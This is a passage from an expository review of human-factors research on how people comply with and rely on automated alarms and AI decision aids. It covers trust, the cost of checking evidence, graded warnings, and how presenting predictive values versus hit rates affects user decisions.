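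### Siding with an aid of similar bias

People may also prefer an aid that predicts "threat" about as often as they would. Suppose an officer working alone would open 10% of bags. If a scanner flags 40%, the officer must disagree with it about at least 30% of all bags, whereas if it flags 5%, the officer could disagree about as few as 5%. An officer who treats disagreement as a sign of poor quality will think less of the scanner that flags more bags, and may discount its predictions of safety as well as its predictions of threat.

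If so, people who use a loose threshold themselves should work better with a false-alarm-prone aid. Bartlett and McCarley tested this with a simulated baggage-screening task. Participants worked alone, with a false-alarm-prone aid, or with a miss-prone aid, and a points system encouraged them to adopt a strict, neutral or loose threshold.

The points did not change which aid people followed more readily. Whatever their own bias, people reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one. This is what we would expect if false alarms reduce compliance, and it does not suggest that people favour an aid that shares their bias.

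The experiment also found no general asymmetry between the two kinds of error in response times or accuracy. It therefore counts against one explanation and adds to the doubt about how regularly false alarms harm reliance.

### Whether trust carries the effect

Several of these explanations assume that errors change behaviour by changing trust. Researchers can examine this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much an aid's error rate changes people's trust and how well trust predicts behaviour among people who experienced the same error rate. If both relationships are present, errors may affect behaviour partly by changing trust.

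In the flight-simulation experiment reported by Chancey and Handley, participants rated their trust in a signaling system's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but there was no sign that it mediated the effect of misses on reliance. A failure to find mediation can mean there is too little data, so the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence for no effect. It favoured the view that trust did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance.

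Chancey and Handley conclude that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust. If people had a separate type of trust that no signal means no threat, misses should have damaged it and so made them rely less. Misses did make people in this experiment rely less, but apparently not by lowering their trust. People may just have learned that they needed to watch for failures themselves.

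The analysis also offers some support for the idea that false alarms can reduce reliance. Among the half of participants who worked under high risk, false alarms were linked to lower reliance through trust in the system's process, perhaps because wrong alarms made people doubt how the system worked. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, the dissertation behind the paper, reports that this path began with trust in performance and continued through the other aspects of trust. Misses did not affect reliance through any of the three aspects.

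Yet false alarms had no detectable overall effect on reliance in the same experiment. They could still have reduced reliance indirectly by lowering trust, for example if that effect was small or something else cancelled it out. The experimenters set the error rates but could not set people's trust, so people who trusted the system less may also have differed in other ways that affected their reliance.

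Other studies found a different role for trust. *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2015) found that trust partly explained why people agreed more often with a more reliable system, but not why they responded faster to it. Trust also did not explain the effects of a system's tendency toward false alarms or misses. In the 2019 product-inspection experiment, students who trusted their aid more after training later relied on it more (a correlation of 0.31) but did not comply with it more. This is nearly the reverse of what Chancey and Handley found.

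Part of that correlation may come from combining students who used good and poor aids, since students both trusted the better aid more and relied on it more. The difference between the experiments may also depend on what people have to do when they get a safe prediction. In the product-inspection task, students had to judge a bar and give an answer with every green cue, so they faced the noticeable choice that Chancey and Handley consider necessary for trust to affect behaviour. People who are busy flying may hardly notice that they have a choice.

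### Ignoring alarms without distrusting them

People can also ignore alarms because answering them is not worth the effort. In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey studied this with 56 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated how much of each chemical to order and earned 1.5 points per correct order. Meanwhile, an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, and participants decided whether to click a "repair" button. A right decision about a container earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. Participants could not check whether an alarm was true. The share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group.

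The points alone gave people good reason to ignore the least accurate alarms. If 30% of alarms are true, answering one loses 0.8 points on average (0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2), while ignoring it gains 0.8. If 70% are true, the figures are reversed. Ignoring an alarm also leaves more time for the ordering task.

Participants answered more than 90% of alarms when the PPV was 70% or 90%. At lower PPVs, they answered far fewer, at rates close to the share of alarms they believed to be true. This was only partly rational, since they would have scored better by ignoring every alarm with a PPV of 10% or 30%. But it suggests that they were responding to the odds, and the correlations support this. How often they answered alarms correlated more strongly with how accurate they thought the alarms were (0.65) than with how much they said they trusted them (0.35). When Wiczorek and Manzey analysed both together,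 trust did not mediate the effect of perceived accuracy.

The trust ratings followed a different pattern from behaviour. Trust was lowest when half of the alarms were true, and somewhat higher when only 10% were. Wiczorek and Manzey think the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarms were. People can confidently ignore an alarm that is nearly always wrong, but they can't tell whether to believe one that is right half the time.

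This is not strong evidence that trust has no influence. Each group had only 10 to 12 people, and participants rated their trust in the alarms on a single scale. An imprecise measure can hide a real mediating effect. But Wiczorek and Manzey cite a similar result by Bustamante (2009), and other work finds that trust leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, trust in an automated adviser accounted for about 20% of the variation in how often people followed it (the square of the 0.45 correlation).

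Whether false alarms reduce reliance depends partly on why people ignore them. An officer who skips red-labeled bags because most searches waste time has no reason to trust the green labels less, but one who has lost faith in the scanner may start checking green-labeled bags too. Compliance would fall equally in both cases, but reliance would fall only in the second. If experiments differ in which response they mostly produce, that could be one reason why false alarms reduce reliance in only some of them. Researchers could test this by giving people the same alarms, varying only how long each response takes, and measuring both compliance and reliance. If people ignore alarms only to save time, longer response times should reduce compliance but leave reliance unchanged.

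## When users can check the evidence themselves

In the chemical-plant experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, people could only answer an alarm or ignore it. In many jobs, people can also cross-check an alarm by looking at the underlying evidence before deciding. An officer can open a red-labeled bag at once, let it pass, or study the X-ray image first. After a green label, the officer can accept the prediction or check it.

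Low compliance is harder to interpret when users can check the evidence themselves. An officer who immediately opens few of the bags flagged red may be ignoring the flags or checking the evidence first. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that ignoring alarms harms safety, while checking them all reduces productivity.

### When checking pays

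A check is worth making if it causes less loss than the errors it can be expected to prevent. Schuler describes a version of this rule, proposed by Yang in 2024, for a check that always reveals the truth. Someone who makes such a check loses C and nothing more. F is the loss from acting when there is no threat, and M is the loss from missing one.

| Prediction | Expected loss from acting unchecked | Expected loss from not acting |
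|---|---|---|
| Threat | (1 − PPV) × F | PPV × M |
| Safe | NPV × F | (1 − NPV) × M |

The user should check if C is smaller than both losses in the row.

Suppose a needless search takes 5 minutes, missing a prohibited item is as bad as losing 500 minutes, and a close look at the image takes 30 seconds. The looser scanner from the earlier example has a PPV of 16%. Searching a red-labeled bag without a close look at the image therefore wastes 4.2 minutes on average (0.84 × 5), and letting the bag pass is as bad as losing about 80 minutes (0.16 × 500). The officer should look closely at the image first, since 30 seconds is much less than either loss.

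Of the scanner's 9,410 green-labeled bags, 5 contain the item. Accepting a green label loses 16 seconds on average (5 / 9,410 × 500 minutes), and opening the bag loses 5 minutes, so the officer should accept the label.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, checking after an alarm is worth most when the PPV is 50%. It is worth equally little at 10% and 90%, because in both cases the user can be right nine times out of ten without checking.

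### Alarms with and without a check

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek studied checking in four experiments with 256 students (*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, 2014). As in Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical-plant experiment, the students ordered chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers, showing a red light for those it classified as faulty and a green light for those it classified as sound. The system detected 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. Each student worked with one of five base rates of faulty containers.

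| Faulty containers | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% |

The scoring was also the same, so misses and false alarms were equally costly.

The 56 students in the first experiment could not check the evidence themselves. Wiczorek and Manzey's study also had 56 participants, so the two papers probably report the same data. At low PPVs, the average response rates looked like probability matching, but few individuals behaved that way.

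Of the 35 students with a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms in the second half of the experiment, 3 answered nearly all, and 16 fell in between. Even this last group mostly answered more alarms than matching would predict; for example, they answered 66% when the PPV was 50%.

In the second experiment, 80 students could check a container by opening a menu and waiting for a heat image that always revealed its true state. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 70%, and even at a PPV of 10%, no student ignored as many as 90% of the alarms. Students mostly complied without checking only when the PPV was 90%.

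As a result, students made better decisions when the alarms were less accurate. They made the right decision after 98% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, but after only 82% when it was 70%. The improvement took time, and students in the three groups with the lowest PPVs completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

Manzey and colleagues describe the checking at low PPVs as "over-checking", but it may not have lost the students many points. At a PPV of 10%, ignoring an alarm lost 0.4 points on average (10% of the 4-point difference between right and wrong). Checking one lost about half a point, which is close to breaking even. This estimate comes from the 14 lost orders, which at 1.5 points each were worth 21 points per block, and from the roughly 40 to 55 alarms these groups saw per block, most of which they checked. Eight seconds of ordering at the pace of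 the first experiment earned about 1.1 points, but the students lost too few orders for each check to have lost them that much.

Students checked almost every alarm at a PPV of 10% and far fewer at 90%. This difference is harder to justify, because a check prevented the same expected loss in both cases. Students accepted a 10% risk of a needless repair but not a 10% risk of a miss. This fits a fear of missing threats, which may also explain the extra second looks in the cancer-screening version of the digit search. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people find a mistake easier to accept if they made it by following the system.

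### Small doubts about safe predictions

In the first experiment, every student whose green lights had an NPV of 86% or higher accepted at least 90% of them in the second half. Even at an NPV of 41%, when green lights were wrong more often than right, only two of the ten students treated nearly all of them as alarms.

The students who could check were much more sensitive to the NPV. When it fell from 98% to 93%, the share of green lights they checked rose from zero to about 40%. The same fall had no visible effect in the first experiment. A 7% chance of a fault may be enough reason to check a container, even though it is a poor reason to repair one unseen. Researchers can therefore miss a loss of confidence in predictions of safety if their experiment doesn't let people check.

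Gérard and Manzey's 2010 experiment found a similarly strong response. But in both studies the base rate rose with the number of misses. In the 2014 experiments, it rose from 5% to 18% between these two groups, so students may have checked more because they saw more faulty containers, whether or not the system had missed them.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. But the PPV and the NPV always moved in opposite directions in their study, as in Schuler's experiment, and this could have hidden such an effect.

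When an alarm system signals safety only by staying silent, people have to keep watching the evidence to check that prediction. *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) studied this checking by tracking the eye movements of 65 engineering students in a flight simulation. The students steered with a joystick, managed fuel and watched four gauges, on which 16 faults appeared every ten minutes. Four groups had an alarm that missed one, two, four or five of the 16 faults, and a fifth group had no alarm.

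Students whose alarm missed five faults spent about as much of their time looking at the gauges as students with no alarm. They still detected more faults, because the alarm alerted them to some they would have overlooked. Students whose alarm missed only one or two faults spent less time on the gauges and more on steering.

### Longer checks and busier users

The checking rule predicts that people will check less when each check takes more time or effort. In their third experiment, Manzey and colleagues required 60 students to inspect both temperature and pressure whenever they checked, which lengthened a check from about 8 seconds to about 14. Students checked somewhat less than in the second experiment, especially after green lights, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Checking was still the most common response to alarms at every PPV up to 70%.

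The fourth experiment kept the eight-second check but gave another 60 students a third task, replacing the coolant in parts of the plant. The extra task changed their behaviour much more.

| | Two tasks (second experiment) | Three tasks (fourth experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Main response to alarms at a PPV of 10% | Check | Ignore |
| Main response at 30% and 50% | Check | Check |
| Main response at 70% | Check | Comply |
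| Green lights checked at an NPV of 93% | About 40% | About 9% |

The busier students may have checked the evidence only when the prediction was very uncertain, because each check took time from two other tasks. Extra work can therefore raise compliance with accurate alarms and lower compliance with inaccurate ones, without changing anyone's opinion of the system. This explanation is simpler than Manzey and colleagues' suggestion that the busier students trusted the system more, and more trust would not lead people to ignore alarms with a PPV of 10%.

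It is less clear why a third task mattered so much more than a longer check. Perhaps people notice neglected work more easily than a few extra seconds. The comparison is also between separate experiments, and the later two had only 12 students per group, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

In all four experiments, complying with an alarm took only a couple of clicks. If complying meant evacuating a building or shutting down a reactor, people would probably check more often before acting, even at a high PPV.

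### Observed behaviour and the best policy

Schuler used the checking rule to calculate what the 125 students in the joystick experiment should have done. Students earned up to 10 points per trial for tracking and 5 for a right decision about a threat. Tracking scores were 3.97 points lower on trials where students looked at the images. Checking can raise the total score only if it lowers the tracking score by less than 2.5 points, because even at a PPV of 50% a student who guesses will be right half of the time. By this estimate, students should never have checked. They should have ignored every alarm if the PPV was below 50%, complied with every alarm if it was higher, and accepted every safe prediction.

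The table shows how students responded to alarms in the first and last quarters of the experiment.

| PPV | Best response | Complied unchecked | Ignored | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Ignore | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 33% | Ignore | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | Ignore | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | Comply | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | Comply | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

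Four of the five groups moved towards the best policy. The fifth group, with a PPV of 46%, complied more over time, although complying and ignoring were almost equally good at that PPV. Unchecked reliance rose in every group but ended at 33% to 66%, below the best policy of 100%.

The estimate that students lost 3.97 points by checking is rough. It compares trials on which students chose to check with trials on which they chose not to, so if weaker trackers checked more often, the true loss was smaller. But at a PPV of 46%, where checking was most valuable, the conclusion would change only if the loss were below 2.3 points (0.46 × 5). At 18%, the loss would have to be below 0.9 points.

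Schuler's meta-analysis suggests that people switch from mostly checking predictions to mostly following them unchecked when the PPV of alarms reaches about 70% and the NPV of safe predictions reaches about 60%. These figures are unlikely to apply everywhere. The data on checking came from only three articles for alarms and two for safe predictions, and the checking rule implies that the switching point depends on how much time and effort a check takes. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, when alarms had a PPV of 70%, people mostly checked them if they had two tasks and mostly complied if they had three.

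### Graded warnings

If users cannot check everything, a system can help them choose what to check. A likelihood alarm divides threat predictions into levels, such as "warning" for a probable threat and "caution" for a possible one. This gives users information that an alarm with a single threshold leaves out, though it doesn't make the system more sensitive.

The looser and stricter airport scanners can be combined into one that shows "warning" for bags that both would have flagged and "caution" for bags that only the looser one would have flagged.

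| Label | Bags with threats | Safe bags | Chance of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warning" | 83 | 99 | 46% |
| "Caution" | 12 | 396 | 3% |
| "Clear" | 5 | 9,405 | 0.05% |

The extra level helps only if the officer should respond differently to the two kinds of alarm. Suppose the officer cannot check the evidence, and missing a threat is 10 times as bad as a needless search. With a single red label, the officer should open all 590 flagged bags, which means 495 needless searches. With two levels, the officer should open the "warning" bags and let the "caution" bags pass. This results in 99 needless searches and 12 more missed threats, which together are as bad as 219 needless searches. If missing a threat is 1,000 times as bad, the officer should open both kinds of bag, and the extra level makes no difference.

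Graded warnings can also help users choose what to check when they can't check everything. An officer with time to check only 182 of the 590 flagged bags would find 83 threats by choosing those labeled "warning", but about 29 by choosing at random.

Wiczorek and Manzey compared likelihood alarms with ordinary two-state alarms in a dual-task experiment, both with and without the option to check the evidence. People trusted the likelihood alarm more, complied with its alerts more, and did better on both tasks. The option to check improved decisions about alerts with either system, but it worsened performance on the other task when people used the ordinary alarm. This would make sense if the likelihood alarm's levels helped people save their checks for the alerts that needed them.

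Adding more warning levels can reduce errors further. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found that people made the fewest wrong decisions with a four-stage system, more with a three-stage system and the most with a binary one.

The benefit of graded alarms may depend on how busy people are. Schuler describes an experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) in which six students each completed roughly 8,000 trials of a joystick task while monitoring a row of numbers. A four-level alarm improved on a two-state one only when the joystick task was difficult. Schuler also describes an experiment by Fletcher and colleagues (2017) in which a graded display did not make people better at telling submarines from other objects on a simulated screen, though it did affect their thresholds and where they looked.

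### Consequences for the threshold

A low threshold does less harm when users can check the evidence quickly. With the 30-second check and the stakes from the first example in this section, an officer using the looser scanner should check its 590 red-labeled bags and accept the rest. The stricter scanner flags only 182 bags, but it misses 17 threats instead of 5. Accepting one of its green labels therefore loses 52 seconds on average, which is more than a check takes, so an officer using it should check all 10,000 bags, even though it raises fewer false alarms.

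The advantage shrinks when the officer is busy. If a long queue makes each check as burdensome as a five-minute search, the officer should open every red-labeled bag without checking it first. The looser scanner's 495 false alarms then take up 2,475 minutes instead of about 250.

A busy officer may also start to ignore alarms, as the students with three tasks did when the PPV was 10%. The looser scanner flags 95 threats and the stricter one flags 83. If the officer answers every alarm from the stricter scanner but randomly ignores more than about one in eight from the looser one, more threats will get through with the looser scanner.

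Designers who need a low threshold can limit this problem by making the evidence quick to inspect and keeping the user's other work moderate. Manzey and colleagues recommend both measures. For dangerous settings where users cannot check the evidence, they recommend an explicit order to respond to every alarm, whatever its PPV. Airline pilots already follow such a rule when their collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to act.

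## Accuracy, predictive values or error rates: what users are told

To decide which predictions to check, users need to know how often each kind is right. A manufacturer can describe a detector's record by its overall accuracy, by its PPV and NPV, or by its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of safe cases in which it gives no alarm). Du and colleagues compared these descriptions in an experiment with two simulated threat detectors. Each detector handled 50 cases, 15 of which contained a threat.

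| | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hits and misses | 13 and 2 | 14 and 1 |
| False alarms and correct silences | 11 and 24 | 4 and 31 |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% |
| PPV and NPV | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% |
| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% |

Users of the less reliable detector need to know that its alerts are correct 54% of the time (the PPV) and its silences 92% of the time (the NPV). Accuracy and error rates don't give either figure without a further calculation.

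Overall accuracy is an average of the two predictive values, weighted by how often each prediction occurs. The less reliable detector gave 24 alerts and stayed silent 26 times, so 54% and 92% average out at 74%. Someone who applies the 74% to both predictions will believe the alerts too much and the silence too little. Recovering the PPV takes two more figures, the base rate and the share of cases that set off an alert:

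hits as a share of all cases = (accuracy + base rate + alert rate − 1) / 2

With an accuracy of 0.74, a base rate of 0.30 and an alert rate of 0.48, correct alerts make up (0.74 + 0.30 + 0.48 − 1) / 2 = 0.26 of all cases. Dividing this by the alert rate gives a positive predictive value of 54%. A user who is told the hit rate and correct-rejection rate needs only one more figure, the base rate, to calculate the predictive value, but has to apply Bayes' rule.

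### One accuracy figure for two kinds of error

Two AI systems can have the same accuracy but opposite weaknesses. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had 175 students classify images of tissue as positive or negative for a fictitious disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labeled 50 of the 60 images correctly and mislabeled the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

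For some students, all ten errors were false positives, which gave the AI a PPV of 75% and an NPV of 100%. For the others, all ten were false negatives, and the two values were reversed. Before they started, one group read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, another read that 20% were wrong, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Students could not tell from either message whether the errors were false positives or false negatives.

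The messages still had some effect. On the ten images that the AI got wrong, students without accuracy information made errors 29% of the time, compared with 20% for those who read "80% correct" and 13% for those who read "20% wrong". Only the difference between the uninformed group and the "20% wrong" group was significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. The groups did equally well on images that the AI got right. General suspicion of the AI did no harm there because the students could see the cells for themselves. Otherwise, doubting both labels equally would also have led them to reject correct advice.

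In this experiment, students made more errors when the AI's mistakes were false positives, so they complied with false alarms more than they relied on misses. Vicente and Matute tested this in two further experiments and found no effect of the type of error.

### Two mistakes in reading error rates

People often misread hit rates and correct-rejection rates. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes the two most prominent mistakes. The inverse fallacy is mistaking a test's hit rate (the chance of an alarm given a threat) for its PPV (the chance of a threat given an alarm). Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to how rare the condition is. Medical training does not reliably prevent these mistakes. In an earlier study by Gigerenzer and colleagues, 79% of 160 gynecologists failed to work out the chance that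 a woman with a positive test had breast cancer.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. A mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. By Bayes' rule, the PPV, or the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, is only about 7%. People often estimate it at 80%, which is the hit rate, or at 70%, which is the hit rate minus the false-positive rate.

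Discussions of these mistakes usually concern positive results, but the mistakes also distort how people interpret negative results. The table shows what someone might conclude from the less reliable detector's rates of 87% and 69%.

| Reading of the two rates | Chance that an alert is right | Chance that silence is right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation with a base rate of 30% | 54% | 92% |
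| Base-rate neglect (threats treated as 50% of cases) | 73% | 84% |
| Inverse fallacy | 87% | 69% |

Base-rate neglect makes alerts look better than they are and silence look worse whenever threats make up less than half of cases. The inverse fallacy has the same effect whenever a detector gives more alerts than there are threats. With more alerts (24) than threats (15), the PPV must be lower than the hit rate. There are then also fewer silences than safe cases, so the NPV must be higher than the correct-rejection rate. Detectors with a loose threshold usually give more alerts than there are threats, so publishing their hit and correct-rejection rates is likely to encourage compliance and discourage reliance.

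Counts are easier to work with than percentages, but many people still get the answer wrong. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025), medical and psychology students calculated the PPV of a single positive test. They answered correctly 36% of the time when given counts of people and 22% of the time when given odds and likelihood ratios. A supplier who knows the base rate can avoid these errors by calculating the PPV for the user.

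### The drone-surveillance experiment

In the experiment by Du and colleagues, 60 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while a detector checked four photographs from simulated drones for a person. If it found one, a red alert appeared and a synthetic voice announced "Danger"; otherwise it stayed silent. Participants could report a threat at once or switch to the photographs first, but they could not see the tracking display while viewing the photographs. Each trial lasted ten seconds and offered up to 10 points for tracking and 5 for detection.

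Du and colleagues gave each participant one of the three kinds of information. They explained what the figure meant, had participants calculate it from an example until they got it right, and kept the detector's own figures on the screen throughout. Every participant used both detectors, for 50 trials each, and received feedback after every trial. Compliance meant reporting a threat after an alert without looking at the photographs, and reliance meant neither reporting nor looking when the detector gave no alert.

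| | Told accuracy | Told PPV and NPV | Told hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, less reliable detector | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Reliance, more reliable detector | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Compliance, less reliable detector | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Compliance, more reliable detector | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Total score, less reliable detector | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Total score, more reliable detector | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

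The kind of information people received strongly affected their reliance. With the less reliable detector, people who knew the predictive values relied on its silence far more than the other two groups did. With the more reliable detector, they relied on its silence significantly more than people who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. Compliance did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only about 20 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

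People may have taken whatever figure they saw as the chance that the current prediction was right. For silence from the less reliable detector, the three groups had seen 74%, 92% and 69%, and their reliance followed the same order. For its alerts, they had seen 74%, 54% and 87%, and their average compliance also followed that order. If so, stating the predictive values raised reliance because the figure for silence was high, and may have lowered compliance because the figure for alerts was low. The explanation works less well for the more reliable detector, where groups that saw nearly the same figures for silence, 90% and 89%, had reliance of 80% and 60%.

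Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, and the people who relied least on the less reliable detector gave it the highest average rating.

What people were told affected their scores less than their reliance. People who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower overall than each of the other groups. Detection scores did not differ between groups, but this group's tracking was worse, probably because they looked at the photographs more often. People who knew the predictive values did not score significantly higher than people who knew only the overall accuracy, even though they relied on the less reliable detector's silence nearly twice as often. Checking more of its alerts may have used up some of the time this saved. The experiment is therefore better evidence against publishing hit and correct-rejection rates than for replacing accuracy with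 predictive values.

Even that comparison was unequal, because Du and colleagues did not tell participants the base rate. One group received the predictive values, while another received hit and correct-rejection rates, which cannot be converted into predictive values without the base rate. The practice trials may also have misled participants about the base rate, since half of them contained a threat, compared with 30% in the experiment. Du and colleagues acknowledge the omission and suggest testing whether people use hit and correct-rejection rates better when they know the base rate.

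People could have learned the base rate from the feedback. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) suggests that people can adapt to a base rate they have not been told. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with a prediction from an AI. When few pairs showed different people, participants became more inclined to answer "match". But adjusting to a base rate is easier than combining it with two error rates.

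### How much reliance was best?

Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as the "gold standard of optimal behaviors". By this standard, people who knew the negative predictive value (NPV) did well, since their reliance rates of 84% and 91% were close to the NPVs of 92% and 97%. But relying on silence exactly as often as it is right is probability matching, which does not maximise the number of correct decisions.

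Under the scoring rules, however, the best policy was to rely on the detector's silence every time. A miss lost the participant at most 5 points. With the less reliable detector, 2 of 26 silences were misses, so checking after a silence could gain at most 0.38 points on average (2/26 × 5). With the more reliable detector, it could gain at most 0.16. In the pilot study that Du and colleagues used to set the scores, adding the detection task to the tracking task lowered the tracking score by 3.7 points per trial. This is a rough estimate from nine people, but even a fifth of that loss would outweigh the gain from checking.

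By this stricter standard, all three groups relied too little, but the group that knew the predictive values still came closest to the right level, so the ranking of the three kinds of information does not change. Under this standard, however, even that group was not close to the right level, and someone who relied on silence 100% of the time would not have been relying too much.

The same applies to compliance, for which Du and colleagues treat 54% and 78% as optimal. Checking an alert could gain at most 2.3 points with the less reliable detector and 1.1 with the more reliable one, again less than 3.7. Participants should have reported every alert from the more reliable detector without looking. With the less reliable one, reporting an alert and ignoring it were almost equally good, because a hit lost half a point for each second before the report. But participants in every group often looked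 first. Some said that the tracking task was boring and that they preferred looking at the photographs, so their low compliance may be weak evidence of how they judged the alerts.

### A hit rate presented as accuracy

Du and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which fit their results fairly well. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that telling people the PPV of a system for identifying soldiers improved their trust in the system and use of it. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found no sign that telling people a monitoring system's hit rate helped.

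Telling users a hit rate can do harm, particularly if they take it for a general measure of quality. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, had 645 people without medical training search mammograms for cancer. Only 12 of the 200 images showed cancer. Most participants used a simulated AI that drew a red box around suspicious areas, and some of them learned its "accuracy", which was 33%, 67% or 83%. These figures were hit rates, because they described only how often the AI marked the cancer when there was one.

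All three versions also marked 47 of the 188 cancer-free images. With the 83% version, 58 images had a red box, and the box was on a cancer in 10 of them, for a PPV of 17%. Of the 142 images without a box, 141 were free of cancer, for an NPV of 99.3%. Participants who knew only the 83% figure could not have worked out either value.

Overall, people who learned the hit rate reported more cancers that were not there, and they missed just as many real ones. False alarms increased only with the 33% and 67% versions, although the 83% figure should have misled people most if they had mistaken the hit rate for the PPV. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the AI too much, or stopped using it because the figure was low.

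The comparison with people who had no AI favours the second explanation. Participants who used the 33% version without knowing its hit rate gave fewer false alarms than people with no AI, perhaps because the absence of a box reassured them. Those who knew the hit rate gave about as many false alarms as people with no AI. They may have concluded that the absence of a box means little when the AI finds only a third of cancers. If so, they lost reliance on the AI, even though 97% of its unmarked images were cancer-free. But Kunar and colleagues analysed false alarms on marked and unmarked images together, so the additional false alarms among participants who knew the hit rate could also have come from marked images.

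### Told the base rate, shown a biased AI

Von Felten and colleagues told people how common each disease was, rather than how accurate the AI was. In their online experiment, 46 people in the UK decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease. The instructions gave the base rates in words, describing colds as the "most prevalent human disease", influenza as "common" and dengue as "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases in Europe.

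Participants diagnosed 60 patients with each of two AI models. For each patient, they made a diagnosis from ten symptoms, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of all three diseases. The other was trained on data in which dengue was greatly over-represented (class imbalance), so it diagnosed dengue too often. Participants did not know this. Von Felten and colleagues chose cases on which both models were right exactly half the time, so overall accuracy cannot explain any difference between them.

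| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |
| Effect of advice on the odds of choosing dengue over a cold | Down by about 20% | Up by about 60% |

People mostly rejected the unbalanced model's advice, even when it was right, but the advice still made them choose dengue more often. Over the trials, they also became more likely to choose dengue in their first answer for each patient, before they saw the model's diagnosis. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that this model made people neglect the base rate more.

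Of the three diseases, dengue is closest to a threat and a cold is closest to safety. The unbalanced model diagnoses dengue too readily, like an alarm with a low threshold, so a rational user would comply with it less and rely on it more than with the balanced model. The study cannot show whether people did so, because its measures combine all three diseases. The 12% figure might mean that people rejected all the model's suggestions, or only its dengue diagnoses.

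Von Felten and colleagues drew the patients from synthetic data with as many cases of dengue as of colds, so dengue was much more common in the experiment than the instructions implied. Someone who believed the instructions had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, but when the diagnosis was right, the researchers counted the rejection as a failure to follow good advice. People also initially chose influenza about as often as a cold, which von Felten and colleagues interpret as base-rate neglect. But someone who read the symptoms well would have done the same, because the two diseases were equally common in the data.

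The change in people's first answers is harder to dismiss, and it matters for experiments that use the first answer as an unaided baseline. If frequent threat predictions make people more inclined to see threats on their own, the baseline changes too, and counting only how often people switch their answers will understate the AI's influence.

### Predictive values for one place only

Predictive values are correct for only one base rate. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, an AI detected 69% of cancers and correctly cleared 96% of healthy women. Half of the 758 exams showed cancer, so the AI's PPV was 95% and its NPV was 76%. If the same AI screened a population in which 1% of women had cancer, and its error rates stayed the same, its PPV would be about 15% and its NPV 99.7%. A clinic with that population would encourage far too much compliance and far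 too little reliance if it copied the study's predictive values into its instructions. Suppliers can quote the hit rate and correct-rejection rate without knowing where a customer will use the product, but someone has to calculate the predictive values for each place.

*Is a score enough?* (2025) proposes that whenever an AI gives a radiologist a score, it should also show the false discovery rate (1 − positive predictive value) and the false omission rate (1 − negative predictive value) for a threshold set at that score.

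These figures also affect how people judge someone else's reliance. In an experiment summarised by 2 Minute Medicine, 1,334 adults acted as jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did so among those told the AI's false omission rate. The experiment measured blame, so it does not show whether radiologists would rely on an AI differently if they knew the rate.

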